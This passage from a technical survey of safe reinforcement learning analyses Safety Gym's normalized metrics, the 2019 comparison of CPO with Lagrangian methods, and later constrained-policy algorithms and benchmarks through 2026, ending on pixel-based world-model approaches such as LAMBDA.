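Suppose PPO has a return of 25, a cost of 65 and a cost rate of 0.07 in some environment, and another agent has a return of 15, a cost of 35 and a cost rate of 0.035. The agent's normalized return is $15/25 = 0.6$. Its violation is $(35-25)/(65-25) = 0.25$, which means its cost exceeds the limit of 25 by a quarter as much as PPO's does. Its normalized cost rate is $0.035/0.07 = 0.5$.

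The violation score becomes unstable when PPO is only slightly over the limit. If PPO's cost were 30 instead of 65, the denominator would be 5, and the same agent would score 2.0. If PPO's cost were 225, the agent would score only 0.05. In each case, the agent exceeds the limit by the same 10 unsafe steps per episode. If PPO met the limit, the denominator would be $10^{-6}$ and the agent would score 10 million. One environment with a small denominator can therefore dominate an average over many environments.

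A violation can't be negative, so an agent can't make up for unsafe behaviour in one environment by being very safe in another. For the same reason, chance variation pushes the average violation up. If three training runs end with costs of 20, 25 and 30, their average cost equals the limit of 25, but with PPO's cost at 65, their violations are 0, 0 and 0.125, which average about 0.04. Ray and colleagues therefore ask for an average violation of zero "or within noise of zero".

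A normalized return of 1 is neither a maximum nor a suitable target for a safe agent. In the earlier example with direct routes and detours, the fastest policy has a return of 54 and the best policy under the limit has about 40, so the latter would score about 0.75. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for the real environments, so it is hard to judge how much a score of 0.5 could be improved. The normalized cost rate that meets the limit depends on PPO's cost rate. The threshold of 0.025 corresponds to a score of 0.36 if PPO's cost rate is 0.07, but to 0.125 if it is 0.2.

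### SG6 and the full benchmark

Ray and colleagues report averages over several groups of environments. SG18 contains all 18 constrained environments. SG6, a smaller set for researchers with limited computing power, contains PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointButton1, PointPush1, CarGoal1 and DoggoGoal1. It includes every robot, every task and both constrained levels.

At the training lengths used in 2019, three runs per environment take 450 million steps on SG6 and 2.16 billion on SG18, about five times as many. The single Doggo environment in SG6 accounts for two-thirds of the SG6 steps because its runs are ten times as long as the others.

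SG6 has an easier mix of environments than SG18. Four of its six environments use Point, the easiest robot to control, and only one is at level 2. The Lagrangian version of TRPO had a normalized return of 0.565 on SG6 and 0.331 on SG18, while CPO had 1.021 and 0.784. Comparing one algorithm's SG6 score with another's SG18 score would therefore favour the algorithm tested on SG6.

### The 2019 experiments

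Ray and colleagues tested unconstrained PPO and TRPO, Lagrangian versions of both, and CPO. They included the unconstrained algorithms to check that high returns and low costs conflict in these environments. For the constrained algorithms, they set a single limit of 25 on the aggregate cost of each 1,000-step episode.

Training lasted 10 million steps for Point and Car and 100 million for Doggo. Each update used 30,000 steps (30 episodes) for Point and Car, and 60,000 steps for Doggo. The policy and value networks each had two hidden layers of 256 units. The researchers ran every combination of algorithm and environment three times. They tuned the settings of each class of algorithm by hand and warned that the results did not show the best each class could do.

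The SG18 scores at the end of training were as follows.

| Algorithm | Normalized return | Normalized violation | Normalized cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO kept more than three-quarters of PPO's return, but more than half of PPO's excess cost remained. The Lagrangian methods eliminated nearly all of the excess cost but lost at least two-thirds of PPO's return. If their violations of 0.026 and 0.018 count as noise, both Lagrangian methods rank above CPO, although CPO's return is more than twice as high. Neither Lagrangian method dominates the other on SG18, because the TRPO version has a higher return and the PPO version has a lower cost rate.

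The score tables do not report variation between runs, and each method had only three runs per environment. The small gap between the two Lagrangian methods may therefore be due to chance. CPO's violation is more than 20 times theirs over 54 training runs per method, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

The averages hide large differences between robots.

| Algorithm | Point: return | Point: violation | Car: return | Car: violation | Doggo: return | Doggo: violation |
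|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.436 | 0.975 | 1.158 | 0.909 | 0.688 | 1.513 |
| CPO | 1.005 | 0.353 | 0.794 | 0.361 | 0.552 | 1.065 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.348 | 0.054 | 0.373 | 0.004 | 0.0 | 0.021 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.565 | 0.014 | 0.374 | 0.022 | 0.054 | 0.019 |

With Point, CPO matched PPO's return with about a third of PPO's excess cost. With Doggo, CPO earned only about half of PPO's return and exceeded the cost limit by slightly more, even though PPO ignored cost. Excluding the Doggo results would lower CPO's average violation from 0.59 to 0.36.

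PPO-Lagrangian kept Doggo's cost low but had a normalized return of 0.0. A robot that makes no progress towards its goals is unlikely to enter danger zones, so it can meet the cost limit without learning anything useful. The ranking rule still places PPO-Lagrangian above CPO. TRPO-Lagrangian did little better, with a return of 0.054. Unconstrained PPO learned to walk Doggo to its goals, and the Lagrangian methods found safe policies with useful returns in several Point environments, so the difficulty seems to be learning to walk and to avoid danger at the same time.

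CPO's violation was lower at level 2 (0.428) than at level 1 (0.757), but this may be an effect of the normalization, because PPO's cost is much higher at level 2 and makes the denominator larger. If PPO's cost were 65 at level 1 and 200 at level 2, CPO's scores would mean about 30 unsafe steps over the limit at level 1 and about 75 at level 2.

### The contradiction with the 2017 results

OpenAI wrote in its release post that Lagrangian methods were "surprisingly better than CPO, overturning a previous result in the field". Achiam, one of CPO's inventors, helped produce this finding.

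The 2017 and 2019 results conflict less than they appear to. In 2017, the primal-dual method also usually ended within the limit, and Achiam and colleagues criticized it mainly for its behaviour during training. The main new findings in 2019 were that CPO's final policies exceeded the limit and that its cost rate over all of training was more than twice that of the Lagrangian methods. Because the cost rate is an average over training, it does not show whether the Lagrangian methods had stopped overshooting the limit. Achiam still described oscillation and overshoot as shortcomings of these methods in his 2021 thesis.

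### Approximation errors in CPO

Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's failure to approximation errors. In his thesis, Achiam reports more specifically that CPO correctly enforced the limit on the surrogate cost, and infers that the surrogate must have been a poor estimate of the true cost. That would make the line search an unlikely main cause, since it checks the surrogate. The error could instead come from the change in visited states, too few episodes, or an inaccurate cost value network. CPO's theory also concerns discounted cost, while the 2019 limit applies to undiscounted cost. Neither the paper nor the thesis measures how much each of these contributed.

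*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) instead attributes the problem to the linear and quadratic approximations that CPO uses to compute a step, and argues that they are more harmful in large, complex control problems. This explanation fits poorly with Achiam's account. If the linear approximation were the main cause, the surrogate itself should have exceeded the limit, unless the line search had already corrected the step.

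An explanation based on approximation error also has to account for why the Lagrangian methods, which learn from similar estimates, still roughly met the limit. One possible reason is that they correct for a persistent error, while CPO does not. Suppose each update raises the true cost by 10 more than the surrogate predicts. When the cost is 35, CPO chooses an update that is predicted to lower it to the limit of 25, but the error cancels the reduction and the cost stays at 35. The next update has the same result. A Lagrangian method raises its multiplier after every update that leaves the cost above 25, so the penalty grows until it outweighs the error. This mechanism would produce the 2019 pattern, but the published scores are not enough to confirm that it did.

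### The missing failure predictor

In 2019, Ray and colleagues left out the failure predictor that gave CPO a safety margin in most of the 2017 tasks, so errors in the surrogate could more easily push the true cost over the limit.

The 2017 experiments suggest that this was not the main cause. CPO came close to meeting the limit in both ant tasks without the predictor, and it was never run with one in Point-Gather. But those tasks had fixed kinds of danger and more episodes per update, so the predictor could matter more on Safety Gym. Neither the 2019 paper nor Achiam's thesis reports a comparison of CPO with and without the predictor on Safety Gym, which would be needed to test this.

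The predictor also turns a sudden cost into one that rises gradually as danger approaches. CPO linearizes the expected cost, which can change smoothly with the network's parameters when a policy chooses actions at random, even if each step's cost is either 0 or 1. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) therefore overstates the problem when it says that CPO's linearized constraint assumes a continuous cost function, which would make it unsuitable for rare, all-or-nothing failure signals. The 2017 tasks also had all-or-nothing costs. Rare events do make the gradient harder to estimate, however, and a good predictor could help with that.

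### Harder tasks

Ray and colleagues concluded from CPO's failure that Safety Gym was harder than the tasks CPO had been tested on before. Random layouts and several kinds of danger make this plausible, but the failure is weak evidence for it because the training setup also changed. Each update for Point and Car used 30 episodes, compared with 200 full-length episodes for the ant in 2017. The hidden layers grew from 64 and 32 units to 256 each. Difficulty in walking can't fully explain the failure either, since CPO also exceeded the limit with Point and Car, which don't walk.

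Later experiments on older tasks give mixed results. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) compared algorithms with the same network designs on Safety Gym and the Circle environment from 2017. CPO exceeded the limit in all four tasks, which suggests that its problems are not confined to Safety Gym. The paper attributes the failure to approximation errors, citing Ray and colleagues, but does not test this explanation.

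*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) reports that CPO learned a safe policy on Humanoid-Circle, while PPO-Lagrangian did not. On Ant-v3, which uses a four-legged robot, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian both clearly exceeded the cost limit. Since the humanoid is the more complex robot, complexity does not predict whether CPO will stay within the limit. Lagrangian methods are not reliably safe either. On Swimmer-v3, PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of about 55, well above the limit of 24.5.

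### Tuning

Hand-tuning could have affected the results of both CPO and the Lagrangian methods. The 2017 primal-dual method was tried with only two step sizes for its multiplier, so some of the Lagrangian methods' later success may come from better settings. CPO may also have had poor settings in 2019. Ray and colleagues do not report a search over its trust region size, the amount of data per update or the settings of its cost advantages. The cost advantage settings had a large effect on the ant and humanoid in 2017.

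Ray and colleagues noticed that some Safety Gym sensor readings took large values and suggested that rescaling them might help. *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for Safe Policy Optimization, the algorithm library released with Safety-Gymnasium, reports that normalizing observations consistently gave better results. Its experiments used the same numbers of training steps as Safety Gym but concerned Lagrangian methods, so they do not show that normalization would have brought CPO under the limit.

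OpenAI released the code for its 2019 experiments, so other researchers can test how much of CPO's failure came from its settings by varying them one at a time in the original environments. Neither the 2019 paper nor Achiam's thesis reports such a test.

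## State-based algorithms since 2019

Most algorithms proposed since 2019 still aim to maximize return under a cost limit, as CPO does, but change how each update enforces the limit. Several stay under the limit more often than CPO on navigation tasks, though none has the highest safe return on every task. Some of the published differences come from code and settings rather than the algorithms.

### Proportional control of the multiplier

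Because the multiplier in a Lagrangian method adds up past violations, it is a form of integral control, which engineers know for overshooting. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel replaced it with a PID controller, which adds a proportional term and a derivative term. With $\Delta_k = J_C(\pi_k) - d$, the multiplier is

$$\lambda_k = \max\bigl(0,\; K_P\,\Delta_k + I_k + K_D \max(0,\; J_C(\pi_k) - J_C(\pi_{k-1}))\bigr), \qquad I_k = \max(0,\; I_{k-1} + K_I\,\Delta_k).$$

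The proportional term responds to the current excess and is zero at the limit. The derivative term responds to a rising cost, even one still below the limit.

A toy model shows what the proportional term does. In it, the effects of reward and cost balance at a multiplier of 1, and each update lowers the cost by 10 for every unit the multiplier is above 1 (or raises it by 10 for every unit below). The limit is 25, the policy starts at a cost of 35, and the integral starts at 1 with $K_I = 0.02$. The table compares $K_P = 0$ with $K_P = 0.05$, without a derivative term.

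| Update | Cost, integral only | Multiplier | Cost, with proportional term | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.0 | 1.20 | 35.0 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 24.9 | 1.45 | 22.1 | 1.03 |
| 6 | 15.0 | 0.99 | 23.0 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 20.7 | 0.55 | 24.9 | 0.98 |
| 13 | 35.1 | 1.01 | 25.2 | 1.01 |

With only the integral term, the cost returns to the limit by update 3, but the multiplier has by then reached 1.45, which lowers the cost further to 15. While the cost is below the limit, the multiplier falls far below 1, and the cost is back at 35 by update 13. The oscillation continues without shrinking. With the proportional term added, the multiplier starts higher and falls as soon as the cost does. The cost never drops below 21.7 and stays within 1 of the limit from update 8 on.

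The proportional gain $K_P$ still needs tuning. With $K_P = 0.25$, the first update alone would reduce the cost from 35 to 8. Ji and colleagues warn that the multiplier oscillates if this gain is too large and responds slowly if it is too small, so the PID version has three sensitive settings instead of one.

### Projection and first-order updates

Projection-based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO) splits CPO's update in two. It takes the full TRPO step for reward and then moves to the nearest point that meets the linearized limit. In the notation of CPO's update,

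$$x_1 = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{q}}\;H^{-1}g, \qquad x = x_1 - \max\left(0,\; \frac{c + b^Tx_1}{s}\right)H^{-1}b.$$

Another version measures "nearest" by ordinary distance between parameters, which replaces $H$ with the identity matrix in the projection.

In the earlier two-parameter example, with the policy 0.1 under the limit, the reward step is $(0.2, 0)$ and PCPO's projection moves it to $(0.15, -0.05)$. CPO's step is $(0.182, -0.082)$. Both end on the linearized limit, but PCPO gains 0.15 in surrogate return and CPO gains 0.182, because PCPO's projected step no longer reaches the edge of the trust region. When the policy is 0.5 over the limit, PCPO needs no separate recovery rule. Its formula gives $(-0.15, -0.35)$, which removes the whole linearized excess in one step. But that step is nearly twice as long as the trust region allows, so the linear approximation is less reliable.

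PCPO still needs the conjugate gradient method. First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS) avoids it by solving the trust-region problem over all possible policies, not only those the network can represent. The solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(a|s) \propto \pi_k(a|s)\,\exp\left(\frac{A^{\pi_k}(s,a) - \nu A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Here $\nu$ sets the weight of cost relative to reward and $\lambda$ controls the size of the policy update, as in CPO's dual problem. FOCOPS then trains the network to approximate $\pi^*$ using ordinary gradient steps.

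For example, suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. One has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 1, and the other has $-1$ for both. With $\lambda = 1.5$ and $\nu = 0.5$, the target probability of the first action is 66%. If $\nu$ rises to 1.5, that probability falls to 34%. In practice $\lambda$ is a fixed setting and the algorithm adjusts $\nu$ from measured costs, so FOCOPS still has some of the delay of a Lagrangian method.

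Constrained Update Projection (CUP) combines the two ideas. A PPO-like reward update produces an intermediate policy $\pi_{k+1/2}$, and a second round of gradient steps then approximately solves

$$\min_{\pi}\;\; \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{k+1/2}) + \nu\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_k},\, a \sim \pi}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right],$$

with constant factors absorbed into $\nu$. If $\nu$ is zero, the second round leaves the policy alone. As $\nu$ grows, it gives up more of the reward update to reduce cost. *CSPO* objects that the projections in FOCOPS and CUP mainly enforce the limit and need not lead to the best policy of the original problem.

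### Penalties that switch off at the limit

Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O) returns to a penalty, but charges it only on the excess:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_k},\, a \sim \pi}\left[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] - \kappa \max\left(0,\; c + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_k},\, a \sim \pi}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right]\right).$$

The penalty is called exact because a large enough but finite $\kappa$ gives the same solution as the constraint. The cosine problem from the first section is a good test, since no fixed multiple of $\sin x$ could solve it. With the limit $\sin x \le 0.5$, the correct solution is $x = \pi/6$. Adding the penalty $2\max(0, \sin x - 0.5)$ makes the objective 0.87 at $\pi/6$ and 1 at both ends of the interval, so the minimum is at $\pi/6$. With a coefficient of 1, the value at $\pi/2$ drops to 0.5 and the minimum violates the limit.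 The coefficient has to exceed about 1.73, and a user does not know such a threshold in advance.

Setting $\kappa$ very high as a precaution magnifies errors in the estimated cost gradient. Tomilin and colleagues instead start $\kappa$ at 0.01 and multiply it by 1.1 while the policy violates the limit. $\kappa$ takes 49 increases to reach 1, and until then the agent learns almost as if cost did not matter.

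Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), from 2026, is a Lagrangian method with the recovery correction described earlier. The correction amounts to using the multiplier

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\; g(\theta))}{\|\nabla g(\theta_k)\|^2 + \epsilon},$$

where $g(\theta)$ is the estimated excess cost, $\epsilon$ is a small constant and $\alpha$ sets the fraction of the excess to remove. The added part is a proportional term that acts only over the limit and whose gain depends on the slope of the cost. With an excess of 0.5 and $\alpha = 0.3$, the correction is 0.075 if the cost gradient is $(1, 1)$, but only 0.019 if it is $(2, 2)$, because a small step already changes the cost a lot. With $\alpha = 0$, the algorithm is PPO-Lagrangian.

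The drawback is slower recovery where the cost function is steep. *CSPO* reports that the simulated humanoid took an average of 2.3 epochs to get back under the cost limit from flat regions and 6.2 from steep ones, with 20,000 steps per epoch.

### Learning from stored experience

All the methods above discard their data after each update. Off-policy methods store past steps in a replay buffer and reuse them many times, so they usually need fewer interactions with the environment. CPO's bound compares a new policy with the one that gathered the data, so it does not apply when the stored data come from many old policies.

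Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and TD3 are two standard off-policy algorithms. Their Lagrangian versions train one network to predict the future reward $Q_r$ of an action and another to predict its future cost $Q_c$. They then adjust the policy to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[-Q_r(s, \pi(s)) + \lambda\,Q_c(s, \pi(s))\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the replay buffer. SAC adds a term that rewards randomness.

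Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, add a search for safer actions nearby. For each stored state, the algorithm takes the policy's action $a$, tries a handful of small random changes (including no change), and picks the one that minimizes

$$\lambda_s\,\|\Delta a\|_1 + \max(0,\; Q_c(s, a + \Delta a) - d).$$

Suppose the limit is 25, the predicted cost of $a$ is 30 and $\lambda_s = 1$. Leaving the action alone scores 5. A change of size 0.2 that lowers the predicted cost to 26 scores 1.2, and a change of size 0.6 that lowers it to 24 scores 0.6. The search picks the larger change because it has the lowest score. The policy then learns to move towards the safer action, with weight $\mu$. During data collection the agent still takes its original action, so the search affects only training and does not filter out dangerous actions.

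The weight $\mu$ grows whenever the search finds a safer action and never decreases. Liu and colleagues designed it this way so that the pull towards safety would return at full strength if the policy crossed the limit again. This should reduce oscillation, but it may also keep the policy further below the limit than necessary.

### The SafePO study

Ji and colleagues tested the 16 algorithms in Safe Policy Optimization (SafePO), Safety-Gymnasium's companion library, on 54 environments: 40 navigation and 6 velocity tasks for single agents, and 8 velocity tasks in which several policies jointly control one body. The cost limit was 25 in every task. Single-agent algorithms used 20,000 steps per update.

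Their main results table covers the six velocity tasks and the 20 navigation tasks at level 1, with returns as a fraction of PPO's. The following counts are based on these scores.

| Algorithm | Navigation: within limit (of 20) | Within limit with at least half of PPO's return | Median return, navigation | Velocity: within limit (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 3 | 0.26 | 5 |
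| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 | 5 | 0.66 | 4 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 9 | 0 | 0.12 | 6 |
| CPO | 8 | 3 | 0.57 | 6 |
| PCPO | 9 | 1 | 0.25 | 6 |
| CUP | 11 | 3 | 0.25 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | 7 | 2 | 0.30 | 5 |

PPO-Lagrangian meets the cost limit on the most navigation tasks, but usually by making little progress on the task. On the Goal task with Doggo, for example, its cost was 0 and its return was 5% of PPO's. If a method must also keep half of PPO's return, PPO-Lagrangian succeeds on 3 tasks instead of 14, which ties it with CPO, and TRPO-Lagrangian leads with 5, at most a quarter of the navigation tasks.

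PCPO's returns are lower than CPO's on most tasks. This is consistent with the two-parameter example, though an example that small cannot explain the whole gap. The methods differ much less on the velocity tasks. CPO met the limit on all six with a median of 52% of PPO's return, and the other methods' medians range from 44% to 62%.

Many of the navigation results are too close to the cost limit to tell whether the policy meets it. Episode costs vary widely: in tests by Liu and colleagues, methods near the limit on Point Goal had a standard deviation of about 24. SafePO's scores come from 10 evaluation runs for each of several seeds. If that means 30 episodes, the standard error is about 4, so CPO's cost of 27.4 on Point Goal is compatible with a policy exactly at the limit, but its costs of 40 or more on the Button tasks with Point and Car are too high to be.

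Ji and colleagues also looked at costs during training. PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training both far above and far below the limit than CPO did, so CPO was steadier, as Achiam and colleagues had claimed in 2017. The PID version spent less time far above the limit than PPO-Lagrangian, but its median return in the final navigation scores is the lowest in the table.

### Results from 2026

The largest comparison since then used CRAX, the GPU benchmark described earlier. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO and seven constrained or penalized algorithms on eight tasks at three levels, with 10 seeds and 500 million steps per run. A win means the highest return among policies with an average cost below 25.

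| Algorithm | Wins (of 24) | Task levels with a safe policy |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
| PPO | 2 | 12% |
| PID-Lagrangian | 1 | 79% |
| PPO with a fixed cost penalty | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Sauté | 1 | 25% |

CRPO updates the policy to increase reward when its cost is under the limit and to reduce cost when it is over. PPO-Sauté adds the remaining cost allowance to the agent's observation. Tomilin and colleagues call P3O and FOCOPS the strongest baselines and note that PPO-Lagrangian is safe most often but earns less reward.

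Some of these wins depend on a sharp cutoff in cost. On level 1 of Point Goal, FOCOPS had the highest return of the constrained methods, 37.2, but its cost was 25.1, so PPO-Lagrangian won with a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. P3O won level 3 of Spider Lift with a return of 0.1, while PPO's return was 15.6. PPO won twice because its reward-seeking behaviour happened to stay within the cost limit.

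The ranking of the algorithms also depends on the kind of task. FOCOPS scored 64 on level 1 of Point Push, compared with 27 for PPO-Lagrangian, but 877 on the walking task Pathway, compared with 9,137 for P3O. FOCOPS would rank lower on a benchmark with more walking tasks.

Settings unrelated to safety can reverse the ranking. PPO's clip value limits how much an update gains from changing an action's probability. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's return on Point Push from 25 to 81 and P3O's from 34 to 82, while costs stayed near the limit. FOCOPS, which does not use this setting, had a return of 50 in the same sweep of three seeds and 300 million steps. Changing the multiplier's learning rate tenfold had a much smaller effect. FOCOPS's lead on this task therefore depended more on how well the shared PPO settings suited the other methods than on how each method handles the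 constraint.

Final scores also don't measure the harm done during training. P3O learned quickly, but it had the largest total excess on every level 1 task except Point Circle, and its cost during training on Humanoid Velocity averaged more than twice the limit. The slow growth of $\kappa$ could explain this. PID-Lagrangian had a smaller excess than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded the limit, which is the best evidence here that damping works as intended.

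*CSPO* compares its method with 11 others on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds and 10 million steps. CSPO met the limit on all nine and had the best safe return on the four navigation tasks, though some margins were small. On Point Goal it earned 23.8, compared with 23.1 for APPO, which adds a quadratic penalty to a Lagrangian method. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, CSPO earned 2,008 while FOCOPS earned 2,871, also within the limit. CSPO used $\alpha = 0.3$ for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion, and the baselines had no comparable adjustment for each group of tasks.

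The same experiments include C-TRPO, which builds the limit into the trust region. It stayed under the limit on all five locomotion tasks and on Point Goal, but exceeded it on the other three navigation tasks, with costs of 28 to 35. Its return on Point Goal was 19.3, compared with 22.6 for CPO, whose cost was slightly over the limit at 26.9. C-TRPO's more cautious steps near the limit reduced its return somewhat and did not prevent violations where costs were hard to estimate.

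Off-policy methods have reached higher navigation returns with less data. Liu and colleagues trained their off-policy method on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks for 1 or 3 million steps, with five seeds and 100 test episodes per seed. The SAC version met the cost limit on all eight tasks, with average costs between 0 and 14.4. On Ant Velocity, its return was 2,886 at a cost of 7, compared with 1,331 at a cost of 22 for plain SAC-Lagrangian.

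Staying that far below the limit was not always worthwhile. On Car Goal, SAC with a PID multiplier had a return of 34.8 at a cost of 23.1, while the SAC version of SGPC had a return of 31.8 at a cost of 13.0. Both count as safe under Ray and colleagues' ranking rule, so the first ranks higher because of its better return. The extra margin was more useful at a stricter limit of 5. On Hopper Velocity, a task with a one-legged robot, TD3-Lagrangian had a cost of 390, while both versions of SGPC had costs below 1.

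The gap between off-policy and on-policy methods is largest on Point Button. The TD3 version of SGPC reached a return of 33.8 at a cost of 8.8 after 3 million steps, whereas CSPO reached 10.2 at a cost of 24.4 after 10 million. Even unconstrained PPO reached only 26.1 in the SafePO study. The papers used different code and evaluation procedures, so the exact ratio means little. But if a constrained method can achieve a higher return than unconstrained PPO, much of the on-policy methods' shortfall on this task comes from slow learning rather than from the cost limit.

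This advantage shrinks when simulation is fast. Tomilin and colleagues trained SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian for 500 million steps each on four tasks, using 2,048 parallel environments, and neither was better overall. SAC-Lagrangian met the limit on all four tasks and scored 4,988 on Humanoid Height to PPO-Lagrangian's 2,719, but it scored lower on Point Goal and Ant Velocity. In a timing test on Reacher Reach, a full run took 41 minutes with unconstrained SAC and 13 with PPO. Off-policy learning is therefore most attractive when each step takes a lot of time or money, as it would on a real robot.

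### CPO in different codebases

The newest ranking, from CRAX, does not include CPO, but older codebases allow a comparison. Ji and colleagues ran OpenAI's 2019 code and Gronauer's RL-Safety-Algorithms library on the same tasks as SafePO, and the CSPO experiments used OmniSafe. For each codebase, the table gives the average cost of CPO and then of a Lagrangian method (based on PPO in OmniSafe and on TRPO in the others). The cost limit is 25.

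| Code | Point Goal | Car Goal | Point Button | Car Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | 49.8 / 23.5 | 62.3 / 26.0 | 75.3 / 23.0 | 91.3 / 19.5 |
| RL-Safety-Algorithms | 51.3 / 18.0 | 31.3 / 22.8 | 81.3 / 21.8 | 82.5 / 15.8 |
| SafePO | 27.4 / 22.9 | 40.7 / 27.3 | 40.2 / 32.3 | 43.7 / 26.9 |
| OmniSafe | 26.9 / 22.0 | 27.4 / 26.8 | 25.0 / 24.1 | 33.3 / 25.8 |

CPO has the higher cost in all 16 comparisons on these navigation tasks, as in the 2019 results, but the gap is much smaller. With OpenAI's code, CPO's cost was two to almost five times that of the Lagrangian method. In OmniSafe, the difference was below 1 on two tasks and at most 7.5, and CPO's returns were similar to PPO-Lagrangian's. The large violations of 2019 were therefore partly caused by the implementation or its settings.

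On the velocity tasks, the ranking of CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian depends on the implementation. CPO met the limit on three of the six tasks with OpenAI's code, five with RL-Safety-Algorithms and all six with SafePO, while TRPO-Lagrangian met it on four with each.

CPO's results also depend on training length. Liu and colleagues trained it for only 1 or 3 million steps, and its average cost exceeded the limit on six of eight tasks. Its return on Point Goal was 7.1, about a third of its return in OmniSafe after 10 million steps. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that on-policy methods may need more data to converge, so this comparison measures CPO's sample efficiency rather than its final performance.

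Several known differences between the codebases could explain CPO's improvement:

- **Network size:** SafePO (for most robots) and the CSPO experiments used 64 units per hidden layer, compared with 256 in 2019.
- **Data per update:** SafePO and the CSPO experiments used 20 full-length episodes per update, fewer than the 30 used for Point and Car in 2019. More data therefore cannot be the reason for the lower costs.
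- **Line search:** OmniSafe's lenient cost test, described earlier, should make CPO less safe, so it cannot explain the improvement either.
- **Evaluation:** SafePO's scores come from separate test runs after training, while the CSPO experiments average over the last 100 training epochs and leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

The smaller networks remain a candidate, but none of these studies changed one choice at a time.

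Other algorithms' results depend just as much on the implementation. On Car Button, Ji and colleagues measured a cost of about 150 with FOCOPS's original implementation. Their own implementation reduced the cost to 30, but it also reduced the return from 53% of PPO's to 4%. In the CSPO experiments, PID-Lagrangian's return on Point Goal was less than a third of PPO-Lagrangian's, but the two returns were almost the same on the CRAX version of the task.

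One reason may be that the gains have different units. SafePO applies a proportional gain of 0.1 to the excess per episode, so an excess of 10 adds 1 to the multiplier. CRAX applies a gain of 10 to the excess per step. For an episode of 1,000 steps, the same excess adds only 0.1.

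## Algorithms that learn from pixels

State-based algorithms receive the direction and distance of nearby hazards as numbers. Pixel-based algorithms receive camera images and have to learn what hazards look like while learning to avoid them. LAMBDA, Safe SLAC, SafeDreamer and ActSafe use neural networks that compress past images into a short summary and predict rewards and costs from it. Each has met a cost limit on some Safety Gym or Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but the evidence that they are safe during training is weaker.

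### Why images make the problem harder

At level 1 of Point Goal, the sensor vector has 60 numbers. A 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 numbers, none of which is a distance, so the policy has to learn, for instance, that a larger patch of a certain colour usually means a closer hazard.

A robot that drives past a hazard loses sight of it but could still reverse into it. The best action therefore depends on the whole history of images and actions, not only on the latest image. Because that history keeps growing, algorithms compress it into a latent state, a vector that a neural network updates after every action and image.

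Cost events are also rare in the data. A policy at the limit of 25 is unsafe in 2.5% of its steps, so a network that always predicted "safe" would be right 97.5% of the time without identifying a single unsafe step. As the policy becomes safer, it collects even fewer unsafe examples. State-based algorithms face the same imbalance, but they receive the hazard's distance as an input, whereas a pixel-based algorithm has to learn from the same few events which part of the image mattered.

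In 2026, Tomilin and colleagues tested how well ordinary algorithms learn from images in CRAX. They trained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS with a convolutional network and shifted the images at random to make learning more robust. On five of the eight tasks, no algorithm learned a meaningful policy. Even PPO, which ignores the constraint, failed on these tasks, so much of the difficulty there lies in learning the task from images. On level 1 of the other three tasks, Point Goal, Point Push and Point Circle, every algorithm earned less reward from the robot's own camera than from sensor readings, and still less from the outside camera. The constrained algorithms gave up reward without reliably staying within the safety limit.

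### Learning from imagined experience

Unlike the four algorithms in that test, LAMBDA, SafeDreamer and ActSafe use world models. All three build on the Recurrent State Space Model, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in 2019. Its encoder updates the latent state $s_t$ from the newest image, the last action and the previous latent state. Its predictor estimates a distribution over the next latent state, $p(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t, \theta)$, without using the next image. Here $\theta$ is the network's weights. Other parts of the network reconstruct the image from the latent state and predict the reward and cost.

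Training compares these outputs with recorded images, rewards and costs, and also pulls the predictor's and encoder's distributions towards each other. The predictor can then run on its own from a single latent state, generating a sequence of future states, rewards and costs under any policy without moving the real robot. The robot can drive into a hazard thousands of times in these imagined sequences without causing harm.

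However, the policy also learns from the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that a corner of the arena is free of hazards, the policy will learn to send the robot there.

### LAMBDA: caution from disagreeing models

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduced LAMBDA, short for Lagrangian model-based agent. LAMBDA addresses this weakness by using several world models and constraining the policy with the highest of their cost predictions. The paper's title uses "constrained policy optimization" in the general sense of improving a policy under constraints. LAMBDA is not a version of CPO, since it has no trust region and doesn't solve CPO's linearized problem.

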